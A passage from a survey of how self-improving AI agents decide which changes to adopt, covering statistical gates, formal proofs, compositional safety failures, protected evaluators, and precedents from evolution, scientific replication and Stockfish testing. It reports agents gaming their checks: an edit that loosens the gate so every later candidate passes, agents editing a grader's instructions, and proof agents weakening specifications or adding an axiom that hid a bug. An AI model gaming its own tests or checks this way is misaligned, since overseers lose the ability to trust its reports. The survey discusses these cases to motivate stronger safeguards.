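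*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) deals with medical software, whose users may change how they work as they come to trust or distrust it. Feng's earlier procedures with Emerson and Simon control their error rate only if the data distribution never changes. The new method allows the distribution to change, even in response to earlier approvals, but assumes a known limit on how much any model's expected loss can change between recent periods and the present.

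The method also adjusts how readily it approves updates, by giving more weight to approval rules that would have done well on past batches of data. These rules range from cautious to optimistic. The approved software may decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. Feng proves that the average loss cannot exceed this fixed loss by more than a chosen margin. If the worst possible prediction has a loss of 1, declining has a loss of 0.2 and the margin is 0.05, the average loss is at most 0.25. In simulations, the method learned to decline more often when drops in performance were common, and to approve good updates quickly when the data were stable.

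This guarantee limits the average loss over time but doesn't show that each approved update is an improvement. It depends on correct answers for a fresh sample of cases in every period, and on declining being a safe option. Declining is fairly safe when a doctor can take over, but less so when an agent is halfway through rewriting a database.

### A changed agent writes different candidates

An accepted change can also affect how the agent writes its next candidates. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The limit on false acceptances still holds, because Wu and colleagues' theorem allows each candidate to depend on everything that happened before. But such changes undermine any gate that uses earlier candidates to judge later ones. Hu and Tang's Bayes gate, for example, relies on pilot runs to estimate how good candidates usually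 are.

A larger problem is that a test of current scores ignores how a change affects later candidates. Cai and colleagues construct an extreme case in which an agent solves one of four equally common tasks, and its first change lets it solve a second, a gain of 25 points. Everything the gate can measure up to this point is the same in two possible worlds. In one, the agent's next change lets it solve a third task, while in the other, no later change ever helps. No test of the first change can distinguish these worlds, however many tasks it uses.

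*Huxley-Gödel Machine* measured how well current scores predict later success. It compared its own method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which both favour agents with high current scores. Each method builds a family tree of agents. After each search, the researchers recorded the best score among each agent's descendants, leaving out the agent itself. They then correlated these scores with the estimates the method had used to choose which agents to modify.

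The Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate is the share of tests passed by an agent and all its descendants together. The researchers removed the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant before calculating the correlation, so that no score was used to predict itself. The weighted figures in the table count agents more heavily when their estimates use more test results.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted |
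|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.44 means current scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in descendants' best scores. The family-based estimate did better in every column, but its unweighted lead on SWE-bench Verified is small. The best score among an agent's descendants also depends partly on luck and on how many descendants the agent has.

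The evidence that this estimate leads to better agents is weaker. All three searches started from an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and each had a limit of 800 task evaluations. The final agents solved 34 tasks with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 32 with the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 with SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through. The Huxley-Gödel Machine did use less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

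A Gödel machine compares future utility before each rewrite, while a one-step test ignores it. The scores of an agent's descendants are a rough substitute for that utility. The theorem that connects these scores to the Gödel machine assumes that an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on earlier events and that only the final agent's score matters, so it doesn't cover agents that change their users' tasks as they go.

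### Changes that are safe only separately

A passed test applies to the exact version it was run on. A system that merges several separately tested edits, as Self-Harness does, installs a version that no test has covered.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two updates to an agent that are harmless alone but unsafe together. One adds a person named Bob to a group that may use stored bank accounts, and the other adds a bank account to the agent's memory. After both updates, Bob has access to the account.

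To look for such failures, Zhang and colleagues used existing methods to update an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with no attacker trying to cause harm. They tested updates in pairs, running the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe without the updates and with each one alone, and each update alone left it as useful as before. For groups of three updates, every smaller combination also had to pass.

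| Benchmark | Pairs that failed together | Groups of three that failed only together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

These failures can happen without an attacker. Their rates depend heavily on which updates the researchers paired, so they don't show how often the failures would occur in a working self-improvement loop.

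Adopting one change at a time gives some protection, because the gate then tests each candidate with all the earlier changes in place. But the gate will still miss the failure if no test task uses both changes, for example if Bob never asks for the account during the test.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If memory, instructions and tools each contain ten items, there are 1,300 ways to combine items from two or three of these components, and with 100 items in each there are about 1.03 million. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that tracks which items might interact and checks a combination just before the agent acts on it. The monitor reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% on the three benchmarks and checked 20% to 34% of proposed actions. A language model helps select which combinations to track, so the monitor can miss one that the model wrongly excludes.

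### Changes to the test or the gate

The most damaging change is one to the gate itself. Suppose an edit improves an agent's score by three points and also raises alpha in the gate's settings from 5% to 100%. The improvement is real, so the edit passes. From then on the gate accepts every candidate, so the theorem's limit on each test's error rate no longer holds. Later tests can't reveal the problem because they use the altered gate.

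Changes to the scoring rule can also alter what is being tested. If a language model grades the answers, an agent that can edit the grader's instructions can raise its score without doing better work. Cai and colleagues therefore assume that the grader's prompt, model version and other settings stay fixed for each agent under test.

Current guarantees require a protected evaluator, which means the system must not be able to alter the test tasks, the scoring rule, the record of the risk budget, or the code that decides which version to install. The system also must not learn the test answers in ways the guarantee doesn't account for.

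This protection rules out some useful self-modifications. The system can't correct a flaw it finds in the test, add harder tasks when it outgrows the old ones, or switch to a more efficient statistical method. Someone else has to make these improvements to the gate, though the system can still improve how it writes changes. A Gödel machine has more freedom, since it may replace even its own proof checker.

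*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the restriction by letting AI evaluators improve alongside the agents they grade. It divides the search into periods called epochs and keeps the evaluator frozen within each one. At the end of an epoch, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. After a replacement, the system deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator, so that all agents are judged by the same standard.

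If every evaluator's measured score on the labelled set is within $\eta$ of its true score, the new evaluator's true score can be at most $2\eta$ below the old one's. If $\eta$ is three points, a replacement could be up to six points worse.

Iacob and colleagues tested the method on writing scientific papers, among other tasks. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers from the method's writer, compared with 21.8% from a writer developed at similar cost with a frozen evaluator. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system, but the gap is similar without it, at about 42% and 26%. No human reviewers judged the papers.

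On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the Red Queen system's agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks and the comparison agent solved 75.0%. These percentages match 23 and 21 tasks out of 28, so the difference may be only two tasks.

AI evaluators can also develop biases. A reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The Red Queen system countered this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with the correct labels 80% of the time. This training treats all of those earlier acceptances as mistakes, although some of the papers may have deserved to pass.

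The Red Queen system still has to keep its labelled examples and scoring code fixed. It also reuses the same labelled examples to choose each new evaluator, so the evaluators can gradually overfit to them. For tasks such as paper writing, which have no fixed benchmark, the search can compare agents only within one epoch, so its guarantees don't show that the last writing agent is better than the first.

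SEA is more ambitious, since it combines five procedures that can change different parts of the agent and its training signals. Each procedure uses published results that assume a fixed environment. SEA's gate widens its confidence bounds to allow for shifts the agent itself causes, and it tests whether results are changing over time. Sengupta acknowledges that it is an "open conjecture" whether the original guarantees still hold when the agent influences its own data, evaluator and components. Sengupta adds that a theorem's conclusion can still be true when its assumptions are broken, so such a system may improve reliably, but without a proof that it will.

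## Which properties can still be proved alongside the tests?

Proofs can cover parts of a self-improving system even if no proof covers the whole. A gate can require a proof of each property that someone can state exactly, and test the rest.

Suppose a coding agent rewrites the routine that sorts its search results. A proof can establish that the new routine returns the same list as the old one for every input, because that property can be stated exactly. The agent can then time both routines to find out whether the new one is faster. If the agent retrains its language model instead, nobody can write down what counts as a good answer to every question, so the acceptance test has to score a sample of answers.

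SampCert, a working example described by the Lean proof checker project (Lean, 2026), generates the random noise that protects people's privacy in published statistics. More than 12,000 lines of proof show that its noise-generating routines are correct. In speed measurements, it produced one kind of noise over twice as fast as the diffprivlib library.

Such a proof also reduces the testing needed. Ruling out a one-point loss by testing can take thousands of tasks, but a proof that the new routine always returns the same output as the old one rules it out without running any.

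Learned parameters can fit into this scheme if the proof covers every value they might take. *SEVerA* (Singh, 2026) first proves that an agent obeys certain hard constraints whatever its parameter values, then trains those parameters to make the agent more useful. Training therefore can't break the constraints.

### Proving that a small change is safe

Scrivens's impossibility theorem applies to gates that classify changes from overlapping evidence. Scrivens proposes avoiding it with a gate that only measures how far a change moves the system's parameters.

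Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of a controller that steers a robot around obstacles in a fixed list of scenarios. The margin $m$ is the closest the robot comes to any obstacle. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far the robot's path can shift when the parameters change:

$$\text{shift in path} \le L\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$ is the distance between the new and old parameters. The robot can hit an obstacle only if its path shifts by at least $m$. A change smaller than $m/L$ can't shift the path that far, so the gate accepts every $\theta$ that satisfies

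$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert < r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

These parameters form a ball of radius $r$ around the known-safe point. If $L$ is correct, the gate never accepts an unsafe change, and each check takes almost no computation. But "safe" means only that the robot avoids the obstacles in the listed scenarios, and passing the gate doesn't show that the new controller is better.

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 parameters added to it. The model counted as "safe" if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. This requirement is weak and does not test for harmful output.

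All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. The gate therefore accepted 50 of 142 safe changes, or 35.2%. That percentage depends on how many changes Scrivens drew from each region. At the same safety rates, 100 changes from inside and 50 from outside would have given 68%.

The GPT-2 result also depends on an estimate of $L$. Scrivens measured how perplexity responded to random changes and multiplied the resulting estimate by five for safety. Random changes can miss the direction in which perplexity rises fastest, so this doesn't prove that the estimate is large enough. The formula gave a radius of about 97, which Scrivens cut to 2.53. The eight unsafe changes were more than about 3.8 units from the centre, or 1.5 times the smaller radius. If any of them were within 97 units, the estimate of $L$ was too low.

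The constants that Scrivens could prove allow only about 3.5 training steps for a model of GPT-2's size and 2.3 for one with the dimensions of a seven-billion-parameter model.

### How far small steps can go

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports further trials, mostly on small controllers. With proved constants, every change sampled inside the balls was safe, but the balls' radius was 0.009 for a controller with 84 parameters and 0.00003 for one with 17,408.

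Scrivens also compared the ball with 18 classifiers, all of which accepted some unsafe changes. The ball accepted all 500 changes it was tested on without an error, but these changes were about 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. When Scrivens tested the ball on changes of the larger size, it accepted none.

A system can move further by chaining balls. It moves to a better point inside the current ball, measures the margin there, and builds a new ball around that point. Over ten balls, a 240-parameter controller improved its score by 10.4% on average. In the run Scrivens reports in detail, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050, which left less room for later changes.

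The margin grew as a simulated robot arm improved at reaching for targets. But when Scrivens added obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001, and one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. With a correct bound, the run would have accepted none, so an estimated constant was probably too low.

The largest trial trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The model counted as safe if it passed a check with ten adversarial prompts. 79% of the steps fell within the ball and were accepted without running the prompts. The other steps triggered 42 new checks, and the model passed them all. It ended up 234 ball radii from its starting point.

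When Scrivens used 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and finished with a score of 98%, which Scrivens counted as unsafe. But Scrivens calculated the ball's radius from a margin of 1.0, which assumes the score could fall from 100% to zero before the model became unsafe. If 98% is already unsafe, the margin was at most 0.02 and the radius should have been at least 50 times smaller. Long chains also depend on repeating the original safety check, which for a language model is itself a test on a sample of prompts.

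### Checking the rules around a learned model

Properties of the ordinary software around a learned model, including the gate, are easier to prove than properties of the model itself. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, a self-improving program that may act on the outside world only with a single-use token. A control component issues the token after approving that particular action.

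Soni wrote a simplified model of this mechanism and had a checker examine all 291 states the model can reach. It found no state in which the program could act without a token, use a token twice, or keep acting after a supervisor had stopped it. Soni also gave the checker deliberately broken models to test whether it could detect violations. It found the shortest sequence of steps leading to each violation, including a four-step sequence that bypassed the token requirement.

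Another check covered all 72 possible inputs to a model of the acceptance gate. The gate adopted a change only if the change strictly improved verified correctness and passed security tests. The system couldn't edit its acceptance criteria and could undo any adoption in one step.

This shows that the modelled gate follows its rule, but not that the rule is statistically sound. Soni describes a rule with no significance threshold, which makes it a greedy gate with extra safeguards. It can still accept useless changes by chance, even if the code is flawless. In one run, the loop raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70% and rejected a candidate that had only become more confident. Soni presents these results as measurements, separate from what the checker proved.

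The real program may also differ from the model. To find differences, Soni replays records of the program's actions through the model and treats any action the model forbids as an error. A million legal records passed, but they were synthetic, and replaying records tests only the behaviour they contain. Monitors also check the running program, but only a sample of its actions. Soni acknowledges that these measures make undetected differences less likely but do not rule them out.

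### Are proofs still too expensive?

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives the traditional explanation that verified software is rare because people have to write the proofs by hand. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the verified compiler CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. AI agents have made this explanation much weaker.

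In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents to verify xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days, including building its proof framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. It also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. Whenever the researchers changed the code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. Such repair is especially useful for a self-modifying system, because each modification can invalidate earlier proofs.

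The researchers still did much of the design. They found the agents good at completing proofs but bad at choosing the abstractions that made the proofs manageable. Several times an agent added lemmas for days without making progress, and the researchers had to discard its work and restart with a more precise goal.

For *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify security software, and a proof tool confirmed 49,280 separate claims about the code. For most modules, the proofs rule out errors such as reading outside the program's memory but don't show that the program computes the right result. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand, based on a single comparison between six hours of supervision and about six weeks of work by a junior developer.

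Success rates are high when the task is well defined. *RAIN* (2026) reports that its system proved more than 90% of the theorems in several software benchmarks, and that a general coding agent using GPT-5.4 did slightly better. Whole projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 projects. The best agent proved 87.3% of the required properties but completed only 27 projects. It used GPT-5.5 and had 90 minutes per project, so newer models with more time would probably do better.

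### Proving the right statement

When proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Anthropic reports that its Claude agents took 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of code. Mathematicians already agreed on what the theorem states, but there is no comparable formal statement of "this change improves the agent".

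Proving $U(c) > U(s)$ requires a formal description of the population of tasks and of what counts as a good result. On a fixed list of tasks, if each version always gives the same answer to the same task, running both versions proves which one scores higher on that list, but it is difficult to prove which is better on tasks that aren't on the list.

Specifications are a problem for conventional software too. In interviews with practitioners, *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) found that the bottleneck was sometimes writing the specification rather than completing the proof. *Intent Formalization* (2026) also identifies the lack of formal specifications as a key bottleneck.

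A valid proof can leave a mistake in the specification undetected. In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields in the code that calculates encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. The code passed every proof because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The error appeared only when the program failed to exchange encrypted data with another SSH program.

Agents may also change the statement to make it easier to prove. When the xv6 project kept specifications and proofs in the same file, agents often weakened the specifications. One agent added an axiom that hid a bug. A crash-recovery theorem elsewhere in the project assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about recovering the user's data. An agent had recorded this flaw in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they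 asked whether the work was finished.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports similar problems in a project where agents wrote verified programs to check the answers of other software. Flawed work passed the checks run by the agent that produced it, and independent reviews and tests then found the flaws. A self-improving system therefore has to protect its formal specifications, as well as its tests, from its own edits.

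The incumbent can sometimes serve as the specification. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from one proof language to another and proved 97% of the translations correct without help. The company estimates that the verification would have taken 2.5 person-years by hand. A program was able to generate the specifications because a correct translation only has to match the original. A self-improving system can use the incumbent in the same way to check changes meant to preserve behaviour. But a change meant to improve the system's answers has to alter them, so the old answers can't define what is correct.

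### What a combined gate guarantees

Suppose a gate accepts a candidate only if it has a proof of some property and also passes a statistical test. If the proof checker works and the formal statement describes the real program correctly, every accepted version has the property, however long the chain of changes. The proof uses none of the risk budget, because an extra requirement can only reduce the number of acceptances, so the chance of any false acceptance stays within $\delta$. However, the gate also rejects good candidates for which nobody finds a proof.

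A gate that combines proofs with tests is most useful for failures too rare for a test to catch, such as the occasional deletion of a user's files. A proof that the agent can delete only its own temporary files rules out this failure for every input. But the agent can still write bad code into a file it is allowed to edit, so the gate still needs tests to measure how often that happens.

Tests can also check what a proof leaves out. The main xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a system that did nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can easily run xv6 and see that it produces output.

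The statistical part of the gate still gives weaker assurance than the proofs wherever safety or usefulness depends on learned behaviour. In Soni's program, the control component uses a risk score to decide whether to issue a token, but the verified model leaves out the learned function that calculates the score. If that function rates a harmful action as harmless, the action can receive a valid token without breaking any proved rule, and only testing can estimate how often this happens.

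Even an agent whose only job is to write proofs needs a statistical criterion for accepting changes to itself. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own methods for finding proofs, while a program they can't change checks every proof. That program can establish that a proof is correct, but the system still has to run a rewritten agent on a benchmark to find out whether the agent has become better at finding proofs.

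## What do evolution, science and engineering show about improvement without proof?

Evolution has produced improvements for billions of years without a proof that any mutation is useful. Scientists and engineers also adopt most changes because of their results, without a proof. All three make mistakes, so their value as precedents depends on how those mistakes are corrected and whether a self-improving system could correct its own the same way.

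### Natural selection as a gate

A mutation begins as one copy in one individual. Most mutations soon disappear, but some spread until every member of the population carries them, which biologists call fixation. Survival and reproduction serve as the acceptance test, but the test is noisy because luck also affects how many offspring an individual leaves. The resulting random changes in a mutation's frequency are called genetic drift.

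The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the probability of fixation. *Selection on metabolic pathway function*, a simulation study of how enzymes evolve, writes the formula as

$$\psi = \frac{1-e^{-2cNsp}}{1-e^{-2cNs}}.$$

Here $s$ is the mutation's effect on fitness, $p$ is its starting frequency and $c$ is the number of copies of each gene that an individual carries. $N$ is the effective population size, which is usually smaller than the head count because some individuals leave far more offspring than others. In a diploid species, $c$ is 2 and a new mutation starts at a frequency of $1/(2N)$, so the formula becomes

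$$\psi = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-4Ns}}.$$

In a population of 1,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage spreads to the whole population about 2% of the time, compared with 0.05% for a neutral one. A mutation with a 1% disadvantage almost never does, but one with a 0.01% disadvantage still does about 81% as often as a neutral one.

Natural selection has very little statistical power as a test of a single mutation, since it loses 98% of mutations with a 1% advantage. These losses don't stop evolution, because a large population produces the same mutation many times.

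*Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses the formula as a gate in a simulation that proposes one mutation per generation and accepts it with probability $\psi$. To save computing time, the simulation starts each mutation at a frequency of one half in a population whose members carry one copy of each gene, which reduces the formula to $1/(1+e^{-Ns})$. A neutral mutation then passes half the time, much as a worthless candidate does under a greedy gate with many tasks. A mutation with a 0.1% disadvantage passes 47.5% of the time in a population of 100 and practically never in a population of a million. Population size thus has the same effect as the number of test tasks.

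### The drift barrier

Selection can hardly distinguish a helpful mutation from a harmful one when $4Ns$ is much smaller than 1, where $N$ is the population size and $s$ is the mutation's effect on fitness. In a population ten times as large, selection can act on effects ten times as small. But a nearly neutral mutation also takes about ten times as many generations to spread through the larger population, so selection acts on it over about a hundred times as many births. The smallest effect that selection can act on therefore shrinks only with the square root of the number of births, just as the smallest gain that a statistical test can detect shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks.

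The geneticist Michael Lynch used this limit to explain why organisms still make errors when they copy their DNA. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection favours accurate copying. As copying improves, each further improvement prevents less harm, until the benefit is too small for selection to act on. *Low Base-Substitution Mutation Rate but High Rate of Slippage Mutations* describes this point as the drift barrier.

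The evolution of mutation rates is especially relevant to recursive self-improvement because mutation is evolution's proposer, the process that generates the changes selection tests. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* reports Lynch's estimate that, in a sexual species, selection against a gene variant that causes extra mutations reflects the harm from roughly one generation's worth of them. After that, most of the harmful mutations separate from the variant as parents' genes are reshuffled. The distant effects of a change to the proposer therefore have little influence on whether selection keeps it, and a test of current scores has the same weakness.

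If such a variant causes one extra harmful mutation in every 100 offspring, and each of these mutations lowers fitness by 1%, the variant's disadvantage is 0.01%. It spreads almost as easily as a neutral mutation in a population of 1,000, but has practically no chance of spreading in a population of 100,000.

The evidence across species fits this explanation. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, mutation rates are roughly 100 to 1,000 times higher in vertebrates than in single-celled organisms, which have far larger populations. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) found the same inverse relationship between population size and the rate of DNA insertions and deletions in 14 species.

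Species with large and small populations also differ in many other ways, so laboratory evidence is useful. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that populations quickly evolved lower mutation rates even after researchers deleted one of their DNA repair systems. This suggests that organisms have unused ways to copy DNA more accurately. It is less clear whether the drift barrier explains differences in mutation rate among vertebrates, partly because their population sizes vary less.

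Hu and Tang compare greedy gates to evolution among nearly neutral mutations. Suppose every candidate is one point worse than the incumbent, and each comparison uses fresh tasks and has a standard error of four points. A greedy gate accepts 40% of these candidates. Over 20 rounds with one candidate each, the system adopts about eight changes and loses about eight points, although the measured gains from those changes add up to about 23 points.

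### Accumulated errors and useful detours

Harmful mutations can also build up because a population loses its best members by chance. In a species that reproduces without sex, offspring inherit all of their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes acquire new ones. If the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations all die without offspring, individuals with so few will hardly ever appear again. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this process in 1964, and it became known as Muller's ratchet because each loss is hard to reverse.

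Let $U$ be the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring and $s$ the cost of each. In a standard model, the number of individuals with the fewest harmful mutations is about

$$N e^{-U/s}.$$

If $U$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 2%, this is about 6,700 individuals in a population of a million but only about seven in a population of 1,000, and a group of seven can easily die out by chance.

Sexual reproduction slows the ratchet, since two parents with different harmful mutations can have a child with neither. Software developers can do better by keeping exact copies of earlier versions. But the copies help only if someone compares the current version with them, as in the defences against bio-creep.

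Some harmful changes become useful later. Kimura's formula assumes that nothing else changes in a mutation's lineage while it spreads. *From Bad to Good* studies simulated populations in which that assumption fails, and some mutations that were harmful at first become beneficial. A gate that accepts only immediate improvements would reject such changes. This is a reason to keep some lower-scoring versions as starting points, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, though nobody has to deploy them.

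### Lenski's bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski has provided clear laboratory evidence of long-running improvement by selection. In 1988 he started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. They also freeze samples regularly, so they can revive old bacteria and make them compete with new ones.

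In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported that after 50,000 generations the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor in direct competition. Most of the gain came in the first 10,000 generations, but a curve that keeps rising ever more slowly fitted the data better than one that levels off.

The gain applies to growth on glucose under these conditions. All 12 populations lost the ability to grow on ribose, a sugar absent from their flasks. Half of them also evolved much higher mutation rates. In bacteria that don't exchange genes, a gene variant that raises the mutation rate is inherited along with any helpful mutation it causes and can spread with it.

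### Publication and replication in science

In much of science, journals decide which results to publish, and they often require statistical significance. The Open Science Collaboration tested how well this had worked in psychology by repeating 100 published studies. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015) reported that 97% of the original studies had found a significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did. On average, the effects in the replications were about half as large as in the originals.

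If all 97 original effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. An effect may be real even if its replication fails, because it may be smaller than reported or depend on details that differed between the studies. Still, the journals had published far more false or exaggerated findings than a 5% significance level might suggest. One reason is that researchers run many tests and mostly publish the ones that succeed.

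Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled what this does to research methods over time in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*. In their model, each laboratory puts some amount of effort, $e$, into avoiding errors. More effort produces fewer false positives but also fewer studies. If $W$ is the power of a laboratory's tests, its false positive rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1+(1-W)e}.$$

With a power of 80%, reducing effort from 75 to 1 raises the false positive rate from 5% to 67%. If one hypothesis in ten is true, this raises the share of positive findings that are false from 36% to 88%.

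In the model, the laboratories that publish most are the most likely to pass on their methods to new laboratories. Over many generations, effort falls towards its minimum, though nobody cheats or intends to do worse research. Adding replication, with heavy penalties for laboratories whose findings fail to replicate, slows the decline but does not stop it.

This is a model rather than a measurement of real laboratories, but it closely parallels recursive self-improvement because a way of producing and testing later changes spreads in both. A system that selects whichever version of itself gets the most changes accepted may end up selecting versions that test their changes badly.

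Replication corrects errors because other people collect new data and the original researchers don't control the result. But other researchers may build on a false finding for years before anyone repeats the study. For a self-improving agent, the equivalent of replication is a test on new tasks by an evaluator that the agent can't influence.

Journals can also improve their acceptance criteria. They accept a Registered Report based on the study's plan, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of Registered Reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

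### Fishtest

The chess program Stockfish may be the best engineering precedent for a statistical gate. Its developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that play the changed program against the current one. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, most changes have to pass two tests. In the first, each side has ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. The second uses games six times as long. A change that passes both still needs human review.

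Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes each test as a generalized form of Wald's sequential test. The tests measure strength in normalized Elo, a version of the chess rating scale. On this scale, the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how often games are drawn. In recent results, one normalized point equals about half an ordinary Elo point, or 0.07 percentage points in expected score.

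Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the thresholds as 0 and 2 points for short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for long ones. A test stops when the logarithm of the likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 or −2.94. Since 2.94 is the logarithm of 19, Wald's formulas give error rates of about 5% at each threshold. The table shows the chance of passing for a change worth the same in short and long games, calculated with the usual continuous approximation.

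| True gain (normalized Elo) | Passes short test | Passes long test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.0002% |
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

Fishtest has no lifetime risk budget, but at these rates it would accept only about three of 5,000 worthless changes. Developers could raise that number by resubmitting slight variations of a failed idea, so Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* generally limits them to four or five tries.

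Detecting small gains takes a very large number of games. A fixed-size test that distinguishes 0 from 2 points with 5% error rates needs about 327,000 games. The sequential test averages about 160,000 when the true gain is exactly 0 or 2. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251201-1635* (2025) records an ordinary change that passed after 52,640 short games and 207,690 long ones, scoring 50.16% in the long games. A small speed improvement in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026) took 480,448 short games.

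Changes that simplify the code go through an easier test, with thresholds of −1.75 and 0.25. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) lists one such change that passed after 41,504 short games and 111,234 long ones. By the same approximation, a simplification that makes the program one point weaker has about a 10% chance of passing both tests, so a long series of simplifications could slowly weaken the program.

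The developers therefore also play the current version against a fixed earlier release. *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, a chess programming forum discussion, quotes two such results from late 2025, gains of 44.8 and 40.5 Elo, each with a margin of error of 1.3. These matches easily confirm the total gain, but they are too imprecise to check one typical change. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo over Stockfish 18.

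A change that passes a test under some conditions may not help under others. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) describes chess engine settings tuned for very long games, which passed two tests at that length after 78,172 and 44,360 games. In short games, the same settings appeared to weaken the engine by 1.5 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.5.

### Why measured gains don't add up

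The total gain over an earlier release is typically smaller than the sum of the gains measured for each accepted change. The Stockfish project gives the winner's curse as one reason: only changes that test well are accepted, so their measured gains tend to be overestimates. Another is that test games start from the same collection of opening positions, which tends to favor changes that suit them.

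Companies face the same problem with A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and launch the new version if it does better. Lee and Shen (2018), working at Airbnb, showed that adding up the measured gains of launched features overstates their combined effect, and they devised a correction. Let $a_i$ be the true effect in experiment $i$, $\sigma_i$ its standard error and $c_i$ the measured gain required for a launch. With normally distributed errors, the expected overstatement is

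$$\sum_i \sigma_i\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c_i-a_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The sum covers every experiment, including those that didn't lead to a launch.

Suppose a company tests 100 features in separate experiments, each with a standard error of half a percentage point, and launches those that pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Eighty of the features have no effect and the other 20 each add half a point. The company will launch about nine features with measured gains totaling about 10 points, but their true gains will total about 2.6. To measure the real total, the company can keep a small group of users on the old version, just as Stockfish's developers keep an old release to play against.

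### Programs that learned Go with and without a gate

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used an acceptance test that took much less effort. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far and took its place if it won more than 55% of them. This was in effect a statistical test, since an equally strong network would pass about 2% of the time. A network with a true win rate of 55% would pass about half the time.

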